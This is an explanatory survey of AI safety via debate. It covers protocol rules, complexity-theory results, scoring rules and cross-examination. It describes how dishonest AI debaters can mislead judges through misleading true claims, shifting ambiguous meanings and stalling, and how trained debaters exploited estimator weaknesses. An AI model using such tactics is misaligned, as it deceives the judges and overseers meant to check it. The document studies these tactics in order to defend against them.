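Debaters often challenge several objections in the same round. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing among them, so they let the dishonest debater choose. They called this conservative, because an honest debater who can win when the opponent picks the subject should also win under a fairer rule.

Picking which objection to debate next gives a dishonest debater only a limited advantage. An honest debater that makes only true claims, raises only valid objections and challenges only invalid ones starts the next round on the correct side whichever objection its opponent picks. The dishonest debater can't move the discussion to a sound part of its own argument, because the honest debater hasn't objected to that part. The dishonest debater can only look for the true claim that is hardest to defend or the flaw that is hardest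 to explain.

This protection depends on the honest debater making no mistakes. If it objects to a claim that turns out to be true, the opponent can choose that objection and spend the rest of the debate defending a true claim. A careful honest debater will therefore not object to some claims it finds suspicious.

The rule also works only in experiments, where researchers assign the sides and know who is dishonest. For training, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) suggests that both debaters propose where to continue and that a random draw decides between them. A five-round debate has four draws, so the dishonest debater would win at least one in 15 debates out of 16. Honest debaters would still need to win on subjects their opponents had chosen.

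### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater | Honest debater | Numbers in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 primes up to 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 primes up to 10 | 10 |
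| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 prime between 5 and 10 | 5 |

In round 1, the dishonest debater can reach nine by claiming five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second claim is true, so the honest debater objects only to the first and says the correct count is four. If the dishonest debater conceded, its own total would fall to eight, so it challenges the objection.

In round 2, the dishonest debater has to justify its claim that there are five primes up to 10. It can say that there are three up to 5, which is true, and two between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater can't count 5 again, because it has already said, in answer to a question, that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10.

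In round 3, the judge only has to look at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Seven is the only prime among them, so the honest debater wins the whole debate, even though the judge never counted the primes up to 20.

Splitting the numbers differently doesn't help the dishonest debater. If its counts for the two parts are both correct, they add up to eight rather than the total it claimed, so the honest debater can object to the addition instead.

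A judge could easily have counted to 20 without a debate, but the same method can handle much larger ranges. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds narrow a dispute about the first million or so numbers to a single number.

### How much of the argument the judge reads

Suppose every argument contains three claims and the debate lasts five rounds. Each claim needs an argument of its own at the next level, so one side's full argument tree contains

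1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 arguments.

The judge reads one argument from each level, five in total. With ten rounds, the judge would read ten of the tree's 29,524 arguments.

The judge also reads the opponent's arguments and both sides' objections. With each argument and objection limited to 250 characters, a five-round debate is at most 5,000 characters, or about 850 words. Writing out all 121 arguments for one side would take about 30,000 characters.

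These five arguments are good evidence about the other 116 only if the opponent knew where to look for a flaw. If the tree's only flaw is in one of the 81 arguments at the last level, an opponent who guesses at every branch will find it in about one of every 81 debates.

Deciding the debate on one path also makes each mistake more serious. If any mistake loses the debate, an honest debater who handles each round correctly 97% of the time will get through five rounds without a mistake only 86% of the time. To win 90% of debates, as OpenAI wanted, it would have to handle about 98% of rounds correctly.

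### The 2018 theorem

To work out how far debate could expand the range of questions a weak judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists generally consider such programs practical, unlike programs whose running time doubles with every extra character.

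The theorem is about PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and checking a claimed count of primes. A computer can check the count by testing the numbers one at a time, remembering only the current number and the running total. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

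The proof builds the debate one move at a time. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's program, which outputs yes or no.

- With no debaters, the judge computes *H*(*q*) and can solve only problems within its own reach.
- With one debater, who supplies a piece of evidence *x*, the answer is yes if some *x* exists for which *H*(*q*, *x*) says yes. This covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP.
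- With an opponent who replies with *y*, the answer is yes if the first player can choose an *x* that the judge accepts whatever *y* the opponent chooses. In symbols, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

Choosing where to go on holiday works the same way. A destination is the best choice if the opponent can't name a better one, so a judge who can compare two places can find the best of thousands.

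Further moves add further alternating choices:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

A standard result in complexity theory completes the proof. For any problem in PSPACE, one can express "the answer is yes" as a statement of this kind with a polynomial number of choices. Under perfect play, the first player wins exactly when that statement is true, so the winner reveals the answer.

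Debate of this kind can solve only problems in PSPACE because, as Barnes and colleagues note, a computer can work out who wins by trying every possible sequence of moves, keeping only one transcript in memory at a time.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In a debate about the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and, after a hundred halvings, test whether one number is prime. But an honest debater must know the correct count for every disputed range. For the full range, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) steps.

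Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect any trainable model to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that, in principle, debate can be limited by the models' ability and training rather than by a weak judge. It doesn't cover the case where both debaters have limited computing power and neither can find the flaw.

### Whether human arguments divide into checkable parts

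The theorem applies to problems with a precise form. To apply the idea to ordinary questions, researchers have to assume that people can break the reasoning into small parts and judge each part separately. They call this assumption the factored cognition hypothesis. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible for a substantial share of a model's knowledge, as long as the full argument is allowed to be extremely long.

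Some arguments seem to divide well into smaller claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

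Without recursion, the programmer would write out the whole argument in checkable steps, and the reviewer would point to a faulty step. The judge would still check only one step, but the programmer would have to document every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Recursion saves the debaters this work.

Barnes and Christiano found physics much harder to divide. For some of their questions, they published parts of the argument trees that honest debaters would need. Two of these trees already had about 30 claims with less than half written out. A third, about icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough for a judge to settle. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular claim in this tree, and would have to rebuild that part of the argument.

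The claims at the ends of the branches were also difficult to judge. The two sides' probabilities for the same claim differed by at most four percentage points (about 100% versus 96%). To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even that confidence can leave the conclusion of a large tree in doubt. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%.

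These trees show that an answer experts find clear may need a large argument when every part has to make sense to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers even though they couldn't write such an argument in a reasonable time. The trees come from a handful of puzzles, so they can't show how often arguments are hard to divide.

Some knowledge may not come from step-by-step reasoning. In her interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the training data. To check that claim, a judge would have to go through the data, and do so again for every similar claim.

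*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to think that a division usually exists. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists generally expect that one reasonable kind of computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. So a version of the AI's reasoning that people can check should exist, but it may be far too long to use. If the number of steps were squared, a million steps for the AI would become a trillion for people.

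An argument from accumulated evidence is easy to divide into subclaims, but checking only one of them may reveal little. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a debater who claims that most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support some statistical assumption, with each paper as a subclaim. Suppose the debater counts 66 of 99 papers as support, but no majority supports the assumption. At least 17 of the 66 subclaims must then be false, so an opponent who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the debater counts only 50 papers, one error is enough to reverse the majority, and an opponent who doesn't know where the error is may have to check all 50.

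Li and colleagues therefore add a rule that lets the opponent win by showing that a small number of errors would overturn the argument. Choosing subclaims at random can then work well, even when there are many of them. For example, three levels of 99 subclaims lead to 970,299 final claims. But if every level is as robust as the example with 66 papers, each debate has at least a one-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates would expose one with 95% probability. The drawback of the rule is that a debater loses if its only argument is correct but delicate, such as a genuine majority of 50 to 49.

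### How much context the last claim needs

A judge can understand the last claim in the primes example without reading the rest of the debate, but to understand a claim like "the iceberg's displacement increases", the judge has to know what the debaters have been calling the iceberg. Barnes and colleagues therefore give the judge a document containing every round and tell them to concentrate on the last one, using the others for context.

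For a ten-round debate, this document could be about 1,700 words long. A person could read that within OpenAI's ten-minute limit but would have little time left to think about unfamiliar physics. References such as "(3) implies (4)" shorten the text, but the reader then has to look up what each number stands for.

Earlier rounds can also mislead the judge, because they contain the dishonest debater's most persuasive claims, including true ones that nobody disputed. A judge who reads them may vote for the side with the better overall case, which narrowing is supposed to prevent. Barnes and colleagues do not report a test comparing judges who saw every round with judges who saw only the last.

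### What a concession tells the judge

A debate can end early because the debaters have conceded every objection. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume in this case that the judge would probably have accepted each conceded objection after a debate about it, and that the remaining claims have no obvious flaws that the judge would have accepted. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was not the right way to interpret concessions.

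However, debaters concede for strategic reasons. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if the debate ends now. The dishonest debater, with a 10% chance, gains by raising any objection it would win more than 10% of the time. Say it raises one it would win 15% of the time. Challenging that objection would lower the honest debater's chance of winning to 85%. If conceding would lower it only to 88%, the honest debater does better to concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

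More generally, if conceding leaves a debater with a chance *c* of winning, it should concede any objection that the opponent would win with probability above 1 − *c*. The judge's instruction is accurate only if *c* is 50% or less. A debater who is far ahead loses little by conceding weak objections. A debater who is far behind, with only a 5% chance of winning after a concession, should challenge any objection that is less than 95% likely to succeed. A concession is therefore strong evidence that the objection is valid if it comes from the losing side, but may be very weak evidence if it comes from the winning side, and the judge doesn't know which side is winning.

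Changing the instruction changes how the debaters behave. If judges treat concessions as more damaging, debaters will concede only stronger objections, and judges should then give concessions more weight. The reverse happens if judges treat concessions as harmless. Barnes and colleagues recognised this circularity but didn't resolve it.

A missing objection is no easier to interpret, because the debater may have found no flaw, run out of characters, or decided not to risk the debate on a flaw it couldn't prove. abramdemski (2020) asked the general question in *How should AI debate be judged?*, a July post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Christiano's answer started from the end of the debate, when a judge with no time left makes a best guess. That guess still depends on how the judge interprets concessions and missing objections.

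Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. A judge can then accept anything both debaters agree on and vote against a debater caught in a lie. In training, both debaters may be dishonest, especially at first. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't change the best strategy, as long as judges prefer full honesty to every kind of dishonesty. But if judges don't also prefer smaller lies to larger ones, a model may be unable to learn honesty gradually. A reader of their write-up suggested that the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first, which would reward lying less, but warned that this depends on how judges treat minor errors, since a debater caught on one point will start to argue that the point is irrelevant.

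## Rules for misleading implications, repeated questions and probabilities

Narrowing a debate to one disputed claim makes it harder to change the subject, but it also gives a dishonest debater new ways to win. The debater can mislead the judge with claims that are all true, quibble over whether a claim is strictly true, or return to the same question so often that the debate makes no progress. Barnes and Christiano encountered these problems in debates between people, and their December 2020 update gives a rule for each. It also changes the scoring so that debaters can admit uncertainty without losing for it.

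### Debating what the claims imply

Every statement in the misleading argument about the melting iceberg is true, but the argument lists only what leaves the space below the waterline and omits the meltwater that enters it. If the next round must be about one of the listed statements, the honest debater can only dispute a true statement and lose.

Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round, which they call the meta-debate, about which answer to the main question is better given that round's questions and answers. The honest debater can accept every item on the list and continue the debate on this question. The new round is then about whether the list is enough to settle the water level, where the honest debater can bring up the meltwater that the list omits.

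With this question available, the honest debater can always attack a false conclusion, because either the dishonest debater answered one of the smaller questions badly or its answers don't support the conclusion.

However, the debaters have to argue about the implication by making further claims, which can also mislead. The dishonest debater might reply with true statements about how little of an iceberg shows above the water, which suggest that the extra meltwater is negligible. The honest debater can dispute that implication, but this takes another round. In the end, the judge may have to decide whether a conclusion follows from a statement, without being able to settle it by looking up a fact.

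The protocol that Li and colleagues propose largely avoids this problem by assuming that the players agree at the start on a simple procedure for turning answers about subclaims into an answer about the main claim, such as taking the majority. The procedure may reject a correct argument if people would find its structure hard to check. But debaters arguing about icebergs have no agreed procedure, and the choice of one may be the very thing they dispute.

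The added question also covers only the answer under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who argues correctly for the right verdict but selects and orders its claims to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, a debater could correctly show that a medicine works while quoting only studies that make a competing medicine look dangerous. In the paper's mathematical model, small distortions leave the verdict unchanged, but the information they convey adds up over the rounds. Irving and colleagues (2018) suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. That would discourage such distortions only if the opponent notices them and can explain them to the judge.

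### Comparing answers instead of judging truth

Debaters can also get stuck on whether a sentence counts as true. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, but calling it false seems to suggest that he has hair. Approximations cause a similar problem. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, because the Earth bulges at the equator. If one false claim loses the debate, a debater who says this could lose to one who says that the Earth is flat.

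Under the December rules, the debaters write questions and answers instead of claims. The opponent can propose a different answer to any question, and the judge decides which answer is better. For example, a judge would easily prefer "a sphere" to "flat". The rule also makes an objector commit to an answer instead of only finding fault.

"Better" isn't much clearer than "true", though. A judge may have to choose between "about 20 metres", which is safer, and "21.3 metres", which is more useful if it is right. And if both debaters are wrong, the judge rewards the one who is less wrong, which may help training but doesn't make the winning answer trustworthy.

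Comparing answers doesn't help with a vague question either. Some of the physics problems were so loosely worded that the debaters weren't sure which answer was correct. Barnes and Christiano let them consult a "question-definer", a person who knew about as much physics as the judge and explained what the problem meant without seeing the debate.

### Paying to continue

When a random draw decides who picks the next subject, a dishonest debater can ask the same question in every round and return to it whenever it wins the draw. Suppose the judge could settle the dispute five levels down, but each draw the dishonest debater wins sends the debate back to the top. The honest debater then has to win five draws in a row, which takes 62 draws on average. Limiting the number of rounds would end the debate, but could leave the judge with a question that is still too hard.

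Barnes and Christiano call their remedy recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater loses the points and chooses the next subject. If both would, one is selected at random.

For example, suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a debater loses 0.05 for each further round it requests. If another round would raise its chance of winning from 60% to 90%, its expected reward rises by 0.3 before the deduction, so it should request the round. A debater who only repeats a question gets no closer to winning, and 20 repeats cancel out the reward for a win. Nobody has to decide whether a reworded question is a repeat, because the deduction is the same for every question.

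The penalty for each round is hard to set, and Barnes and Christiano don't suggest a value. At 0.05 a round, an honest debater who needs ten rounds to reach a claim the judge can check might lose 0.5, and may do better to stop before reaching it. A lower penalty does less to discourage stalling. Stalling can also succeed if the honest debater is the first to stop accepting the penalty.

Michael and colleagues charged the judge instead. The judge's score was

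log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate. If the judge's confidence is well founded, going from 84% to 86% is worth about 0.05, so another round is worthwhile only if it should help by at least that much. The researchers didn't charge the debaters, because a debater who expected to lose might have argued badly on purpose to lose sooner. This is less of a concern with recursion payments, since a debater who doesn't want to continue pays nothing.

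Any penalty for continuing may lead judges to end some debates too early. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. But the judges' pay didn't depend on their scores, so impatience may have mattered more than the penalty.

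Elasky revived recursion payments in a 2026 comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. He suggested letting debaters buy a reply to an argument that the opponent had saved for the last turn, but he reported no test of the idea.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Debaters are often unsure of a claim, and an honest one should be able to admit it. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. But a debater can gain by exaggerating if the judge simply picks a winner. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, 99.99% looks like the better estimate, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

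Barnes and Christiano replace the win-or-lose verdict with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) discusses using such rules to train language models to state their confidence, because the usual right-or-wrong reward ignores that confidence. Under the logarithmic score, which is one proper rule, a debater who gives a claim probability *q* scores ln *q* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. The best possible score is 0.

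| Outcome | Honest debater (98%) | Dishonest debater (99.99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true (98% of cases) | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
| Claim false (2% of cases) | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Average score | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The averages are

0.98 × (−0.0202) + 0.02 × (−3.912) ≈ −0.098

0.98 × (−0.0001) + 0.02 × (−9.210) ≈ −0.184.

The dishonest debater still scores higher in 98% of debates, but only by 0.02. In the other 2% it scores lower by 5.3, enough to cancel about 260 of those small gains. Its average score is therefore 0.086 lower than the honest debater's, so training has to reward the average score instead of the number of wins. The 0.086 gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

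Debaters learn this lesson slowly because the large penalty is rare. If a batch of training debates contains 34 such claims, there is an even chance that none is false, in which case exaggeration will look like the better strategy. The logarithmic score can also be too harsh, since a debater who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so it never exceeds 1, and lower is better. But it barely penalises this exaggeration, since the honest debater averages 0.0196 and the dishonest one 0.0200.

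A scoring rule also needs an outcome, and without an answer key the judge has to supply it. Suppose a claim is almost certain, and the honest debater gives it a probability of 99.99% while the dishonest debater gives it 98%. If the expected scores are calculated from the judge's probability, the honest debater gets the better expected score only when the judge is more than 99.6% sure of the claim. This is probably why the physics debates often required judges to be at least 99% confident.

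Debaters will also learn to predict the judge instead of the truth. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) explicitly requires this. A debater might state a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in a study. If the opponent challenges the figure, the judge collects many such judgements and compares their average with it. In Holland and colleagues' version, one challenge takes millions of judgements, even when errors don't grow as the argument proceeds. The constants come from a proof, so a practical version might need far fewer. The check also accepts any figure close enough to the average, which allows the small distortions in Holland and colleagues' model.

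### Answers that depend on each other

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which part is wrong. Suppose a key is in one of two drawers, and the dishonest debater says that it isn't in the left drawer (claim A) and isn't in the right one (claim B). The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has no idea which. If it gives each claim a probability of 50%, treating them as independent would imply a 25% chance that both are true.

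Barnes and Christiano have both debaters answer each question on the assumption that its author's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater now says that A has a probability of 50% and that B, given A, has a probability of zero. Multiplying these gives no chance that both claims are true, which is what the honest debater believes. The rule fits the logarithmic score well, because

ln P(A) + ln P(B given A) = ln P(A and B).

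The scores for the separate answers therefore add up to the score for one forecast about both claims.

However, if A turns out to be false, there is no outcome for scoring an answer that assumed it was true. The assumptions also accumulate. To answer the tenth question, a debater has to imagine that the nine earlier answers are correct, including some it believes are wrong. The author of the questions chooses their order, and so decides which assumptions the opponent must accept first.

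Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle dependence differently in prover–estimator debate. The prover divides its answer into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Two subclaims have four combinations and ten have 1,024, so each round can contain only a few subclaims. The prover then says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and gains or loses in proportion to the error. In the final round, if the estimator gives a probability of 99.99% to claims that are true 98% of the time, a prover who says this is too high earns 0.0199 on average.

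Even specialists can make mistakes about dependence between subclaims. An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined a stable argument using the subclaims' conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

### Tests with people and AI models

Barnes and Christiano developed these rules through debates between people, but they don't report win rates for any of the rules or how many debates used each one. They accepted crowd workers as judges only if the workers answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

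Later training experiments have mostly used simpler debates. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge votes on a complete solution, so the players don't need rules for choosing among subclaims.

Guan and Hou (2026) describe the experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first to train language models in prover–estimator debate. Both players began as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated questions about long stories, while larger models judged the subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to improve its Brier score and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. The debates did not become reliably truthful. The players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges with no useful information.

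Guan and Hou conclude that even when the rules make honesty the best strategy, training may not find it. They argue that the experiment's small scale doesn't fully explain the result. But a model of this size may be unable to give meaningful probabilities about a long story under any rules, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

Models that discuss a question to reach a joint answer have similar difficulties with confidence. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw confidence scores often failed to show which of two models knew more. In one pairing, adjusting the scores to match actual accuracy raised the final accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and well-judged confidence. The models learned to state only a final answer and ignore each other's reasoning,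 so rewarding accurate probabilities doesn't by itself give debaters a reason to argue.

A missing probability can also create a loophole. When Guan and Hou ran debates without training, some appeared to have a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability. In training, a debater could learn to leave out the probability unless the rules gave a missing answer the worst possible score.

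## Ambiguous claims and cross-examination

Narrowing a debate works only if a claim means the same thing in the last round as it did in the first. Barnes and colleagues found that it often didn't. Their rules made the dishonest debater commit to specific claims, but it could still choose what those claims meant, and the strict format made this easier. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, which left little space to define terms, and each new round separated one claim from the text that showed how its author had used it.

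Judges can't simply vote against anyone who makes an ambiguous claim, because honest debaters work under the same limit and make ambiguous claims too.

### One claim with two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false conclusion, Y, and argues in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

The trick is to choose an X with two reasonable meanings:

| Meaning of X | Is X true? | Does X imply Y? |
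|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No |
| Second | No | Yes |

Neither meaning supports both steps, but the next round will cover only one step. The dishonest debater can say it had the first meaning in mind if the honest debater challenges step 1, and the second if the honest debater challenges step 2, so it ends up defending something true either way.

This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. A listener who remembers both versions can notice the retreat, but in a debate with recursion, the judge concentrates on the last round, where only one version appears.

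If a phrase has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent intends. Asking stops working when the phrase has more possible meanings than the debaters can sort out in the amount of text the judge has time to read.

### The iceberg's displacement

The problem came up in a debate about the iceberg with an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

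To see how the trick works, suppose the iceberg contains 1,000 litres of ice, weighing 917 kilograms, and a 100-litre air bubble below the waterline. The iceberg pushes aside its own weight of water, or 917 litres. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles lower.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 817 litres | 917 litres |
| Trapped air | 100 litres | 0 litres |
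| Total | 917 litres | 917 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases by 100 litres, but the extra ice only fills space the air used to occupy, so no water spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase.

Barnes and colleagues list several other ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It could refer to the volume of ice under the water or to the water that the ice's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or that force minus the slight upward push of the surrounding air. "Displacement" could refer to water, air or both. Together with the two meanings of "iceberg", these ambiguities give the phrase up to 18 readings, although some make little sense.

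The point about weight shows what was wrong with neorich's argument that losing the weight of the air lowers the water level. Once the air has gone, the iceberg also has 100 litres less volume above the water, so the surrounding air holds it up slightly less. If the trapped air was as dense as the air outside, the two effects cancel exactly.

### Why asking and explaining were unreliable

An honest debater who asks for a definition after challenging a step has already revealed which meaning would suit the opponent. Asking beforehand avoids this, but the question and answer take up the judge's attention, and the answer may contain new ambiguous terms.

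The honest debater can instead explain the shift. In a sample sentence from Barnes and colleagues, the debater points out that the opponent first used the claim to show that the total displaced water increases, but is now defending only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. The sentence takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed for a whole argument. To follow it, the judge has to find the earlier round, work out what the claim meant there and compare it with the current round. The team thought such explanations might work sometimes, but they weren't reliable in the team's debates. They expected worse results with more complex subjects, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to understand.

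### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters write down, in advance, every claim they might need. This was impractical, because nobody can prepare for every challenge an opponent might make. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later. The team called this cross-examination, and it works as follows:

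1. The system saves a copy of a debater immediately after it writes a claim, an objection or an answer.
2. At any later point, the opponent can choose one of these texts and write a question about it, in up to 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in up to 200 characters, without seeing anything that happened after it wrote the text.
4. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten. The copies that answer can't communicate with each other.
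5. The opponent can show the judge a question and answer of its choice in place of an argument.

The questioning takes place outside the transcript, so the judge reads only the questions and answers that a debater quotes. In effect, a claim means whatever its author would have said it meant just after writing it.

This is impossible with people but simple with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that one can run several copies of the model, or remove the earlier messages of the debate from the model's input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the method as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and then asking it whether a statement is true or false. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines cross-examination with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, so a debater could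 also look for deceptive reasoning inside an earlier version of its opponent.

### The dilemma for a dishonest debater

The saved copy has no information about which step the honest debater will challenge, so it can't predict which meaning will be convenient. It can give the same answer every time or vary its answers.

If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater knows which step is false under that meaning and challenges it. If the answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge two that contradict each other. When a copy gives one meaning with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* questions produce both is

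1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten questions, the chance that the copy gives each meaning at least once is 99.8% if it is equally likely to give either meaning, and 65% if it gives one of them 90% of the time. In the second case, the honest debater can also treat the usual answer as a commitment.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. There are three possible results:

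- **Usually only the ice.** The honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the next step. The water spills over only if the total increases, and an increase for the ice alone doesn't show that.
- **Usually the ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The air doesn't sink lower in the water, because it escapes.
- **No answer, or neither.** The honest debater rewords the question to deal with any reasonable complaint. If the opponent still won't answer, the honest debater quotes the refusals to the judge as evidence of evasion.

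Barnes and colleagues expected the honest debater to win reliably in the first two cases. For the third, they said only that they hoped the method would work.

The judge still has to understand some physics in the first two cases, but no longer has to compare what a phrase meant in different rounds. Cross-examination also lets a debater make its opponent take a position on any question, and the answers can establish claims that both sides accept.

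The question must not reveal the honest debater's plan. If debaters ask about trapped air only when they intend to attack the first step, a copy could learn to infer the attack from the question. A reader of the write-up similarly worried that a debater that can predict how the debate will go could match its earlier answers to its later ones. The honest debater is safest if it asks the same question whichever step it may attack, and chooses the step after hearing the answer.

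### A computation too large for the judge to read

Barnes and colleagues also describe the problem mathematically. They imagine a computer that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Its state, meaning everything in its memory at one moment, is longer than the whole debate transcript. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in a certain state.

If the states were short, the dishonest debater would write down the state halfway through, and *n* rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to a single step, as in the primes example.

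The dishonest debater can describe long states only loosely, but this does little harm in the first round. The exact halfway state that follows from the start differs in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1 in the computer's memory) from one that would lead to the false ending. The honest debater asks for the value of that bit, and the answer shows which half of the computation to challenge.

After two rounds, the disputed stretch may have a loosely described beginning, middle and end. A huge number of middle states may fit some reading of the beginning, and a huge number of others may fit some reading of the end, even though none fits both. The dishonest debater can make each answer fit whichever half is under attack, so the honest debater can't locate the error with any practical number of questions.

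Cross-examination prevents this by sending every question to a copy saved at the start. The honest debater can ask that copy for any bit of any state. If the copy usually gives the same answer for each bit, its answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. The record starts correctly and ends falsely, so it contains a wrong step, which the honest debater can find by repeated halving.

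A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits as its saved copy, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks the copy for that bit several times and quotes an answer that contradicts the changed bit. If the copy has no usual answer, its answers will contradict each other.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

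The 2018 theorem showed that ideal debaters can lead a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues use cross-examination to extend this result to NEXP, a class believed to be larger. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof, which may be exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time.

Suppose a short formula describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and a debater claims that three colours are enough to give every pair of neighbouring regions different colours. The full colouring is too large to write out. In an ordinary debate, the opponent can ask about only a tiny fraction of the regions, and a dishonest debater can invent colours for them as they come up.

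With cross-examination, the opponent asks one copy of the debater for the colour of a region and another for the colour of a neighbouring region. Neither copy knows which pair the opponent is testing, so consistent answers have to come from a colouring fixed in advance. If the map can't be coloured with three colours, at least one neighbouring pair in that colouring must share a colour. The opponent wins by showing the judge the answers for that pair, so the judge can check a colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ regions by reading the colours of only two.

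This result fits known results about games. Copies that can't communicate are like teammates who each have different information. *Constraint Logic*, a paper on the difficulty of games, assigns PSPACE to two-player games of limited length and NEXPTIME, another name for NEXP, to team games with hidden information. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, add that team games with unlimited moves are undecidable, meaning no program can always work out who wins.

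### What the result assumes

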